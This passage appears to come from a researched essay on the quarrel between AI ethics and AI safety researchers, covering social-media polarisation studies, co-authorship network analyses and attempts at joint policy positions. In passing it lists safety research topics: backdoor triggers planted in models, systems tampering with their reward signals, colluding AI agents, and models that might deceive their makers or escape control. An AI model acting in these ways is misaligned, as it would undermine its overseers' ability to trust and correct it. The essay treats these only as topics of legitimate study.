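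The claim that the hostility was one-sided is probably right about open insults between well-known researchers. The examples of ridicule in this dispute come mostly from critics and their allies in the press, and it's hard to find a prominent safety researcher talking about Gebru the way she talked about Yudkowsky. But this impression comes from selected examples. Nobody on the forum had counted insults or compared the critics' behaviour with that of ordinary Twitter users, who are often rude too.

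The claim is much weaker if contempt counts as hostility. Saying that present harms are "vastly overstated", or that a colleague's life's work is less serious than one's own, can hurt as much as a joke about fan fiction. It's also easier for the better-funded side to stay polite, because a safety advocate with a grant and an invitation to a government summit can get a hearing without shouting on Twitter.

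Some of the damage to AI safety's reputation came from its own supporters. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that when worry about AI last peaked, in 2023 and 2024, some of "the least sensible voices" rose to the top through sensational social media accounts. He said they sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thought a backlash was inevitable. This helps explain why "cult" became such a popular insult, though it doesn't make the insult accurate.

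### Anger at harm

Critics have a reason to reject the complaint about tone altogether. If a company's software has helped to put an innocent man in jail, anger at the company is reasonable. People who call that anger tribal treat it as a symptom of belonging to a group, and they ask the injured person to calm down before anyone will discuss the injury. Mitchell's remark about privilege makes a similar point, because people already being harmed can't put the problem aside while others debate the future. The reply to the pause letter likewise expressed anger at exploitative companies and called for specific laws.

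This is a good defence of much of what the critics have said. Gebru may be wrong that billionaires' money steered AI research towards AGI, but her claim is about what people did, and she has evidence for some of it. Laughing at Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story isn't anger at harm, because the story never harmed anyone. The same distinction applies to Gebru's opponents. People who thought her reply to the pause letter was wrong could have said which of its claims were false, but Pirate Wires wrote about her ego instead.

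## How far do social media make the division worse?

Social media probably make the critics and the safety advocates think worse of each other, but didn't create their disagreement. Almost all the evidence comes from research on politics, mostly on Democrats and Republicans in the United States. Hardly anyone has measured the online argument about AI, so applying that research to it is an inference.

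There are some grounds for extending these findings from voters to the AI quarrel. Much of the quarrel took place on Twitter, the platform most of these studies examined, and each group has rude names for the other and strongly believes the other is doing wrong. But few people grow up on one side of this quarrel, as many American voters grow up in a party. AI researchers also meet their opponents at conferences and review their papers, which might restrain them or might give them more to be angry about.

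### Disliking people and disagreeing with them

Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other side as people, rather than disagreement with their views. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", which asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives her own party 75 and the other party 20 is more polarised than someone who gives them 60 and 45, even if the two hold identical opinions about tax. By 2020 the gap between the two ratings in the United States was the widest in 40 years, mainly because people had come to dislike the other party more.

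People in the AI debate can also dislike those they partly agree with. Gebru and Yudkowsky both think the leading companies are reckless and want governments to restrain them, but she has made fun of his fan fiction on a podcast.

People can also be wrong about what the other side believes. Suppose a safety advocate cares a good deal about wrongful arrests and a critic assumes she doesn't. Researchers who surveyed both about wrongful arrests would find that they agree, but would discover the mistake only if they also asked the critic to guess the advocate's answer. Psychologists call an imagined gap like this false polarisation. The gap may become real, because some studies find that people adopt more extreme views when they wrongly believe that political groups are extreme.

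### Do hostile posts travel further?

For *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. In each tweet, they counted the words, such as "hate", that appeared on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. Each additional word of this kind was associated with about 20% more retweets, after they adjusted for other influences such as the writer's number of followers. On gun control and climate change, the effect was stronger among people who shared the writer's politics than among opponents.

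This finding, which they called "moral contagion", has not replicated consistently. In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced it with the original tweets. But when they applied the method to six other collections, on subjects including Covid-19, #MeToo and Brexit, the effect appeared in only two, and in only one of those after they added the original study's controls. They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and in five they predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words did on their own. In collections this large, many things correlate with sharing by chance.

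Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a new, preregistered test on 849,266 messages, which found a 15% increase per word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories and got 12%, with a plausible range of 6% to 19%. Two of these researchers had worked on the original study, so a replication by researchers who doubted it would be more persuasive. Still, there is probably an average effect, though a smaller one than first estimated. It also seems to depend on the setting, as *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found on Chinese social media.

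Mentioning the other side may help a post spread more than moral outrage does. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) counted words that referred to each party or its politicians in about 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news organisations and members of Congress. Each word about the opposing party raised the odds of a post being shared by about 67%. Each moral-emotional word raised them by only about 10%, and words about the writer's own party had no clear effect. On Facebook, posts about the other party also drew many more "angry" reactions.

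The closest equivalents in the AI quarrel would be words such as "doomer" and "TESCREAL", but the 67% figure may be too high for them. It combines a 41% increase for news organisations with a 99% increase for members of Congress, who belong to a party that their followers want to win. Most researchers are less partisan on Twitter than members of Congress are. The data also come from the years before the 2020 election and show only a correlation. Perhaps people share posts about their opponents because those posts tend to contain the biggest news.

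Both hostility and solidarity spread on social media. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* reports on 62,118 Facebook posts from 484 accounts of American politicians, commentators and media sources. After a crisis, people responded strongly to posts that expressed solidarity with their own side. Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation thread attacked the AI companies, not the critics.

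### What the ranking adds

A platform usually decides which posts to show by predicting what each user will click on, reply to or linger over. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested the effects of this kind of ranking on Twitter in February 2023, a month before the pause letter. For each of 806 American participants, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

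The political tweets that the algorithm picked were more hostile to the other party, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about that party, by 0.17. Both effects were modest, but the difference in anger was much larger, at 0.75 standard deviations for political tweets. Users rated the algorithm's political tweets as less worth seeing than those in the chronological set, although Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose the tweets. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

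Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after each tweet, so the change might have worn off within hours. They point to a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues, which studied ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on affective polarisation. But an experiment that changes the feeds of a few people can't show what happens when everybody learns to write for the algorithm. If researchers had already learned that sarcasm gets their posts more readers, the chronological feed would contain more sarcasm too.

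*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of changing how much partisan hostility people saw on X, without replacing the whole ranking. A browser extension reordered the political posts in each user's "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects, before the feed appeared. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, and some of its 1,256 participants saw less hostility than usual while others saw more. Feelings about the other party shifted by a little over two points on a 100-point thermometer, warmer with less hostility and colder with more.

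This is the best evidence that hostile posts cause dislike, because the researchers assigned people to the different feeds at random. The two-point change is small, but it took only ten days. No one knows whether the effect would keep growing over five years of reading about "doomers".

The newest study makes it harder to blame the software alone. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) labelled the basic human values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users and compared them with the posts that X promoted. They trace the mismatch between the feed and people's stated values to tensions in what people engage with, since someone can sincerely want a kinder internet and still stop to read hostile posts.

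### How a few people can fill a feed

In an invented example, 1,000 researchers post about AI, and 30 of them are hostile to the other camp. The other 970 each post once a week, while the 30 each post ten times, and all of their posts are hostile. That makes 970 ordinary posts and 300 hostile ones. If users share the hostile posts enough that each appears in twice as many feeds, readers see 600 hostile posts for every 970 ordinary ones. The hostile researchers are 3% of the group but write about 38% of the posts that readers see.

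Most of the distortion in this example comes from how often the 30 post. Even if people shared their posts no more than anyone else's, the 30 would still supply 300 of every 1,270 posts, or about 24%. A chronological feed would therefore solve only part of the problem. Real researchers may be nothing like this, but studies of political posting find that a small, extreme minority writes most of what people see.

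Readers may also overestimate how angry people were when they wrote the posts. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested this in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023). They used software to find tweets about heated political subjects, such as a Supreme Court nomination, and messaged the writers within 15 minutes to ask how outraged they had felt. They then asked other people to read the tweets and guess how outraged the writers had been. In the first study, with 133 writers and 110 readers, the guesses were about 0.6 points too high on a seven-point scale. Two further rounds, with 190 and 350 readers, gave almost the same result. Readers didn't overestimate happiness. Those who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

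It isn't clear whether readers saw anger that wasn't there or writers exaggerated their anger to impress their own side. Either way, readers misjudged how angry the writers were. A stranger on Twitter couldn't have told whether Bender was furious or only mildly irritated when she called parts of the pause letter "unhinged".

Brady and colleagues then built two imitation Twitter feeds. The writers of the tweets in both had reported equal outrage, but one feed contained tweets whose outrage readers had badly overestimated. Each of the 600 participants saw one feed. Those who saw the overestimated tweets rated the outrage of the whole network at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for the other feed. Some of that gap was inevitable, because the researchers had picked those tweets for sounding angry. But participants also rated the network as more outraged than the individual tweets in it, which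 averaged 5.3 when people judged them one at a time.

Another 1,200 people saw the same kinds of feed and guessed how the network felt about the opposing party. Their average guess was 16 on the thermometer after the overestimated tweets and 48 after the others. This result comes closest to what might be happening between the AI camps. After a week of reading sharp posts by critics, a safety advocate could conclude that the critics despise her, when most of them have never thought much about her.

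### Measuring the argument about AI

Large studies of what people say online about AI have mostly addressed other questions. Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in the public eye*, analysed 368,359 tweets about ChatGPT from 13 February to 4 June 2023, a period that included both the pause letter and the extinction statement. They found five topics, two of them critical. "Ethics" resembled academic discussion of fairness and transparency, and "Concerns" was about what ChatGPT can generate. The critics' subjects were evidently part of ordinary conversation that spring, but the tweets were opinions of a product, so they don't show what researchers thought of one another.

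Two participants in a fellowship on AI and human reasoning studied the quarrel more directly, in an analysis they posted on an effective altruist forum. One of them started with about 50 Twitter accounts that he considered good on AI and found more by looking at whom they followed. He collected about 400,000 tweets from roughly 740 accounts, had an AI system summarise each person's views, and sorted the people into five groups. Two groups took catastrophic risk very seriously, but one was confident that institutions could manage it and the other expected disaster by default. A third group wanted to build AGI quickly, and a fourth wanted to make AI open to everyone. The fifth, the "paradigm skeptics", thought that language models wouldn't lead to AGI and that present harms deserved more attention.

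This suggests that "two camps" is too simple, but it's weak evidence about how many people belong to each group. Someone who starts with 50 accounts he admires and traces their connections will mostly find people those accounts already respect. Critics who had left Twitter, or whom nobody in that network followed, would be missing. He also removed every account with more than 300,000 followers. And the label "paradigm skeptics" could cover both Gebru and LeCun, who agree about little else.

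He also had an AI system extract the main disagreements from a hand-picked set of writings on where AI is heading. They included the speed of progress, the main existential risk and how hard alignment is, but not bias or surveillance, probably because of which writings were chosen.

His colleague compared AI posts on Bluesky and Truth Social, which he used as stand-ins for the American left and right. From about 500,000 Bluesky posts and 70,000 Truth Social posts, he had GPT-5 extract claims from 10,000 on each site. Bluesky was far more uniformly negative, and even when he searched it by hand, he struggled to find posts that plainly described AI as a force for good. The exact figures are unreliable. According to the text, 64% of the Bluesky claims were "very negative", but a reader noticed that in the graph 64% were "somewhat negative" and only 15% "very negative". A reply in the same thread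 described the work as fairly low-effort and exploratory. GPT-5 also sometimes treated jokes as serious claims, which is a serious problem when analysing Bluesky.

Neither analysis measured hostility between critics and safety advocates. A relatively inexpensive study could do so by taking a random sample of posts from researchers on both sides, counting the insults and asking the writers how angry they had been, as Brady's team did with political tweets.

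### Do separate platforms cool a quarrel?

After Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, many academics opened accounts on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, and later on Bluesky. DAIR runs its own Mastodon server, where Gebru and Bender have both posted. The move was gradual, and Bender was still using Twitter in March 2023, when she answered the pause letter there. Many safety advocates stayed on Twitter, now called X, and Coxon announced his resignation there in 2026.

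Keeping the two sides apart online could reduce the division. Mastodon shows posts in chronological order by default, without a ranking that rewards arguments. People who no longer see their opponents' worst remarks have fewer chances to answer them. Some evidence also suggests that meeting the other side online can backfire. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* describes a field experiment in which Bail and colleagues paid American partisans to follow accounts from the opposite camp. Republicans became more polarised. Democrats moved in the same direction, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

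However, people who leave a platform can remain contemptuous of the other side. Milli's team re-sorted the tweets shown to each participant to favour those the person had said they wanted to see. Participants then saw less hostility, but almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on their own party. Attacks on the other party were about as common as before. A platform where most people agree might have a similar effect, with users seeing less abuse of themselves but still enjoying jokes about everyone else. Safety advocates would rarely be there to object to unfair descriptions, and any they later saw in screenshots would probably be among the nastiest.

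In Bail's experiment, people were paid to follow strangers' accounts, which is a poor model of colleagues talking. A critic who follows one thoughtful safety researcher might have a better experience than a Republican whose feed is full of Democratic politicians.

The split hasn't ended the hostility. In the autumn of 2026, much of the ridicule of Coxon and his colleagues came from newsletters, magazines and podcasts, none of which require an account on X. The hostility might have been worse if everyone had still been on one site, but there is no way to test that.

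### A disagreement that doesn't need a platform

The critics could object that this research treats a conflict over power as a misunderstanding. Gebru lost her job after arguing with her managers by email, where no algorithm selected what she read. Whittaker thinks a few companies have too much control over other people's lives, and AlgorithmWatch thinks longtermist reasoning can override people's rights. They would hold those views even if Twitter had never existed, and a safety advocate who expects AI to kill everyone would still find the critics' priorities alarming.

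Evidence on polarisation in general suggests that social media contribute to it but don't fully explain it. Rathje and colleagues note that polarisation in the United States has grown most among older people, who use social media least. They also cite an experiment in which people who left Facebook for a while became less polarised on policy.

Academics feuded long before social media existed. In the late 1960s and 1970s, linguists who had learned from Noam Chomsky fought with him over the place of meaning in grammar, in lectures, journals and letters. The dispute was so bitter that people still call it the linguistics wars.

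Some of the harshest language about AI was carefully considered. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" in a joint statement, and Gebru and Torres made their case about eugenics in a journal. Momentary anger and the way social media ranks posts can't explain either example.

Social media are therefore more likely to have distorted each side's view of the other than its view of AI. This distortion is worth correcting because people who expect contempt are less likely to ask a rival to write a paper with them. But a safety researcher who learned that only 3% of the critics were hostile would still disagree with the rest about whether to spend the next $10 million on alignment or on tests for discrimination.

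## Are researchers as divided as the online debate suggests, and can they work together?

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety rarely write papers together or use their papers to attack each other. They mostly do their own work without discussing the other field. When people from the two sides have cooperated, it has worked best when they agreed on a particular policy or short-term forecast without debating their deeper reasons.

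### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for the divide in the author lists of research papers. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those containing at least one of 114 safety terms (such as "loss of control") or 102 ethics terms (such as "algorithmic bias"). A language model then discarded papers that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

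Roytburg and Miller classed 2,874 papers with only safety terms as pure safety, 2,959 with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and 609 with both as mixed. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that person's papers, and then drew a network connecting co-authors. They left out anyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people in the network.

Homophily is sociologists' term for people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. In this study it means the share of collaborations between authors in the same field, which was 83.1%. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about 50%.

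Overall, 83.1% of collaborations were within a single field, compared with 73.5% of those involving safety researchers and 68.2% of those involving ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields lowers each field's figure but counts only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591 were within a single field.

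The 83.1% figure is harder to interpret than it looks, because 51% of the researchers in the network were mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe it as collaborations between people who work exclusively in one field, but their definitions don't allow that. A pure safety author has never written a paper containing an ethics term, and a pure ethics author has never written one containing a safety term, so the two can't have written a paper together, and a network of pure authors would score 100%. The calculation presumably put each mixed author on whichever side they leaned towards, so someone with six papers on misuse and two on hate speech would count as a safety researcher. The study is good evidence that people mostly write with others who lean the same way, but it doesn't show that four in five collaborations involve people who never leave their own field.

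The labels also depend heavily on vocabulary. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining loan refusals to the people refused could count as safety research if it used none of the ethics terms. The list also includes "testing" and "validation", which almost any experimental paper might contain, so some ethics papers could look mixed. These errors could make the fields seem more or less separate than they are.

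Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, partly to avoid counting papers twice. But a lot of AI safety research circulates only as preprints and blog posts. Many of the "safety" authors in the network may be machine learning researchers who work on reliability and have never worried about extinction.

There is also no comparison with other neighbouring fields. Specialists in machine translation and image recognition probably don't write together much either, and nobody calls that a schism. (Bender dislikes the word for AI ethics and AI safety too, since the two were never one group.)

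The study claims that just 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but its detailed results are about authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and found that the 5% of authors with the most co-authors appeared on 88.1% of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most co-author networks depend on a few very prolific people for their connections, so the result is weak evidence about this particular divide.

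Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The figure was 23.6% for two safety researchers and 15.0% for two ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected this closely to a given safety researcher than to a given colleague in ethics. AI ethics researchers seem to be scattered as well as separate from AI safety, perhaps because they come from law, sociology and philosophy as well as computing.

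### Do the papers attack each other?

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) tried to find out from 3,555 papers what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field, which counting co-authors can't show. The 1,775 ethics papers were all those from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and included preprints. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far it engaged with the other field's views and one for how far it combined ideas from both fields. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high.

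The two scores give four modes of engagement. These are the results for the 3,536 papers whose full text was available:

| Mode | Engages with the other field's views | Combines ideas from both | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 3,373 | 96% | 95% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | A lot | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
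| Critical bridging | A lot | A lot | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | A lot | Little | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Most of the papers (95.4%) don't engage with the other side. Confrontation was more than four times as common in AI ethics as in AI safety, which fits the impression that open attacks come mostly from the critics' side. But both counts are small, with 26 confrontational papers in AI ethics and 6 in AI safety.

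Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scores can't show whether researchers deliberately refused to engage with the other field, although the pair describe "disengagement" that way and the word suggests it. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and most of them probably had no reason to. A researcher who tests whether speech recognition works for people with a stammer, for example, doesn't need to discuss superintelligence. Another 21% of ethics papers and 34% of safety papers mention the other field only in passing.

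"Radical confrontation" may be less hostile than it sounds. A paper falls into this category if it discusses the other field's views at length without combining the two, however politely it does so. One example, the argument that fears of losing control assume AI systems work better than many of them do, is a criticism but not an especially radical one.

The scores are rough as well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, but the check was no longer independent. They also checked only 100 of the papers in the disengaged group, so the three small groups may be missing some papers.

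Even so, only an enormous error in the count of 32 confrontational papers could hide a widespread conflict. Together the two studies show that the fields have little contact and seldom fight openly in print, which is very different from Twitter in the spring of 2023. But reviewers and editors tend to remove insults, and much of the harshest criticism appeared in magazines, podcasts and open letters, which neither study covered. The papers show that most researchers spend their working time on things other than the quarrel, but they can't show what researchers think of each other.

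### Which problems do the two fields share?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the papers' topics. Researchers in both fields study how to explain a model's behaviour, how to keep people from misusing it, and what happens when it meets conditions unlike its training. They also want to know where training data came from, and they complain about weak governance. Their purposes often differ. An ethics researcher may want an explanation so that someone refused a loan can challenge the decision, while a safety researcher may want one to find out whether the model is deceiving its makers.

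Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study racial disparities, facial recognition, software that manages workers, and the collection of data without consent. Safety researchers study hidden triggers planted in a model, systems that tamper with their own reward signals, AI agents that collude, and AI that improves itself. The two fields also use different methods. Ethics researchers often involve the people affected in designing a system, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers trace the internal circuits behind a model's answer, which ethics researchers seldom do.

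The fields overlap most on human values. About 31% of bridging papers and 31% of confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning as a way to improve AI, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers. Bridging papers tend to use a safety method, such as training a model on people's preferences, to address an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. Confrontational papers question whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. The fields have almost no contact on the more technical work. Making models resist deliberate attack is a subject of 20% of disengaged papers, but of none of the bridging or confrontational ones.

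This leaves some useful work undone, because one field's safeguard can cause a harm that the other field studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language in models have made the models biased against marginalised groups. A safety team could easily miss that bias if it measured only how much toxic language remained. An ethics team that found the bias might not know how to remove it without bringing the toxic language back. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that researchers map such conflicts systematically and record who is harmed. Roytburg and Miller similarly propose a test that a model could pass only by both resisting attempts to misuse it and treating different groups fairly.

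Safety and ethics researchers do disagree on some of the subjects they share, such as whether companies should publish their models for anyone to download. Safety researchers worry that criminals can use a published model, while ethics researchers worry that keeping models private lets a few firms decide who may use them and at what price. More joint papers might clarify that choice, but either option would still leave some people worse off.

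*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that some scholars who work across both communities are increasingly trying to map and close the gap between them. One of these scholars, Kasirzadeh, has a post at Google DeepMind as well as at a university, and her DeepMind post might make some critics wary of the invitation to work together.

### Are there really two camps?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that the picture of two opposing camps is false but could become true if people keep repeating it. They describe each side's stereotype of the other and list people who fit neither, including security specialists, open-source developers, regulators and most people outside rich countries. People also disagree about many separate questions, such as whether anyone can measure "intelligence", whether the power of AI companies threatens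 democracy, and whether publishing models is dangerous, and a person's answer to one doesn't reliably predict their answers to the others.

They warn about what political scientists call ideological sorting, where opinions on separate questions cluster into two opposing sets. Suppose everyone who worries about extinction also trusts AI companies, and everyone who worries about bias distrusts them. Each group then has fewer members who can explain it to the other. A safety researcher who also distrusts the companies is valuable because critics may listen to her when they would ignore someone who disagreed with them about everything.

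According to Bristow and colleagues, AI safety and AI ethics have a good deal in common. Researchers in both fields think technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same regulations. Bristow and colleagues think the main disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control, since that affects how urgent the danger seems and even whether the other side appears to be arguing in good faith. They also see a difference in values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's welfare equally, including that of future people, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off now.

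I'd be wrong to treat their case as fully confirmed or refuted by the network data.

The finding that 51% of authors had used terms from both lists fits the claim that many people don't belong to a single camp. The 83.1% figure shows that co-authors still cluster, but people can work in separate groups without holding opposite beliefs.

Bristow and colleagues make five suggestions:

- Governments and other institutions should give different departments responsibility for different dangers, so that nobody has to choose one danger for the whole organisation.
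- People from many backgrounds should work on joint projects, such as an open letter asking for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems.
- Researchers should test disputed claims where they can.
- People should say so publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own.
- The public should have a say in how companies design and govern AI.

The third has already been useful, since the Zurich experiments answered part of the distraction argument. The only drawback of the fourth is that people who do it lose some popularity with their friends. Critics may find the last hardest to accept, because OpenAI and Meta funded or ran some of the examples, and a company that organises the consultation can also ignore the result.

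In a sign of how tense things were in 2024, Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their paper's references to protect individuals, and decided not to name the people who had commented on drafts.

### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a more modest kind of cooperation before most of the public quarrel took place. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people facing an urgent practical problem agree on what to do without settling their deeper disagreement about why. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments with very different religions and philosophies could agree that nobody should be tortured, even though they disagreed about where rights come from.

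Stix and Maas thought this could work in four areas of AI policy: caution about publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection against AI-made disinformation, and protection against surveillance and manipulation. For example, someone worried about present harms might support a law against mass surveillance because police already misuse surveillance, while a longtermist might support it for fear that a future government could use surveillance tools to make its values permanent.

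They also had a tactical reason. If researchers fight in public, politicians may start to treat them as rival interest groups instead of experts. Stix and Maas point to nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left a caricature of the field. They contrast this with the scientists who campaigned together against missile defences and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. The comparison is suggestive, but a few chosen cases can't show that unity affected the outcomes, and the United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to sign the treaty.

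Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind can break suddenly, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. And it is useless if people agree only on something vague, such as that developers should be responsible, so Stix and Maas recommend agreeing on specific measures, such as a certificate that requires a product to pass named tests.

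### Four attempts at common ground

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has both fields in its name. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at its second conference, in 2026. They praised the association but pointed out that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. People at the same conference may still not attend the other field's talks, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give parallel tracks as an example of compartmentalised coexistence. A better measure of success would be whether attendees go on to write papers with people from the other field, which will take a few years to find out.

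In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The signatories' politics varied widely, but that doesn't mean AI ethics and AI safety agree. The statement treats superintelligence as something companies might build, which Bender and Hanna regard as hype. A critic who shares their view could still sign, since banning something impossible does no harm, but she would be supporting a story that she thinks helps the companies.

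Opposition to a federal override of state AI laws is a better example of what Stix and Maas had in mind. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. The AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute both opposed this provision. They didn't need to agree about extinction, because it threatened laws on both discrimination and catastrophic risk. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. State officials and children's campaigners had also objected, so researchers can't claim much of the credit.

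Critics and safety advocates can block a bill together more easily than they can write one. If Congress offered strict rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for overriding state laws on biased hiring software, some safety advocates might accept, but most critics would surely refuse. Stix and Maas warned about this kind of sudden break.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to set out what the two sides agree on. Two groups with very different expectations wrote it together. One had produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds people. The other was Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world at the pace of earlier technologies. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised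 to find none. Nicholas Carlini then drafted a list of what they agreed on, and the others revised it until they were satisfied.

It lists eleven points of agreement. Several are about policy: developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should examine models during and after training, whistleblowers need better protection, and governments need their own experts. The writers also agree that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that today's systems shouldn't control anything critical. They think a company that secretly made very rapid progress in AI would be dangerous, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress will be so rapid.

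The two sides still disagree about the long run. The three *AI 2027* writers gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their middle estimates for AI that can do virtually everything people can. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find.

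Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but their agreement doesn't make the forecast correct. The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published less than a year after they made the forecast already make it look doubtful, at least if mathematics counts as science.

The text is also weaker evidence of agreement between critics and safety advocates than it might seem. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of AI hype, but they don't share Gebru's view of where the pursuit of AGI came from or Bender's objection to the term "AI". None of the eleven points is about discrimination or the treatment of data workers. One is that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, which many critics would refuse to endorse.

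### Why some critics refuse

Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that some people reject the idea of building bridges or the suggestion that both sides have something valuable to offer. They believe this is a minority view, but they didn't conduct a survey.

Some critics are reluctant to cooperate partly because of how safety advocates have treated them. People who lost jobs or struggled for funding after documenting harms have heard others call their work a pet issue, or less serious than extinction. They may reasonably wonder why they should now help the people who dismissed them. Other critics think safety advocates recruit talented students into the companies that cause the harm, so working with them would strengthen the industry.

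Unequal funding makes this worse. If a joint project depends on a funder who cares mainly about extinction, the ethics researchers may lend it credibility without gaining much say in what it studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recognise a related danger, that people will invoke the other field's concerns as cover without changing what they do. They also accept that merging the communities may be undesirable, since separate groups can pursue different ideas and catch each other's mistakes.

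AlgorithmWatch objects on philosophical grounds, arguing that real dialogue is impossible while longtermist calculations can override everyone's rights. Safety advocates who don't rely on such calculations could largely remove that obstacle by saying so.

Some critics would work with safety advocates under certain conditions. According to Bristow and colleagues, one condition is that the advocates admit that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. This shouldn't be hard for them to accept, since a warning can be true even if companies profit from it.

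Most of these reasons are stronger arguments against joining the same institutions than against taking the same positions. A critic who distrusts longtermist donors has good reason to turn down a job at a research centre they fund. She and a safety advocate can still testify against the same bill, without her taking the donors' money or accepting the advocate's reasons.

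## How does the quarrel shape what newcomers think of the field?

There is almost no direct evidence on this question, and no published study seems to have followed students or new researchers to see how the quarrel affected their opinions or careers. Surveys of students usually cover AI itself rather than the quarrel. For example, *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) surveyed technology students at a private American university about their awareness of AI's risks and their willingness to use it. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) comes closer. It suggests that a mixture of AI hype and angst may influence engineering students' choices, but its data couldn't test that.

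The closest evidence comes from surveys of working researchers, experiments on how readers react when experts quarrel, and a few forum threads. It suggests that newcomers are easier to sway than people who know the subject, and that insults make people trust experts somewhat less. It doesn't show that anyone has chosen or left a career because of the quarrel.

### What researchers worry about

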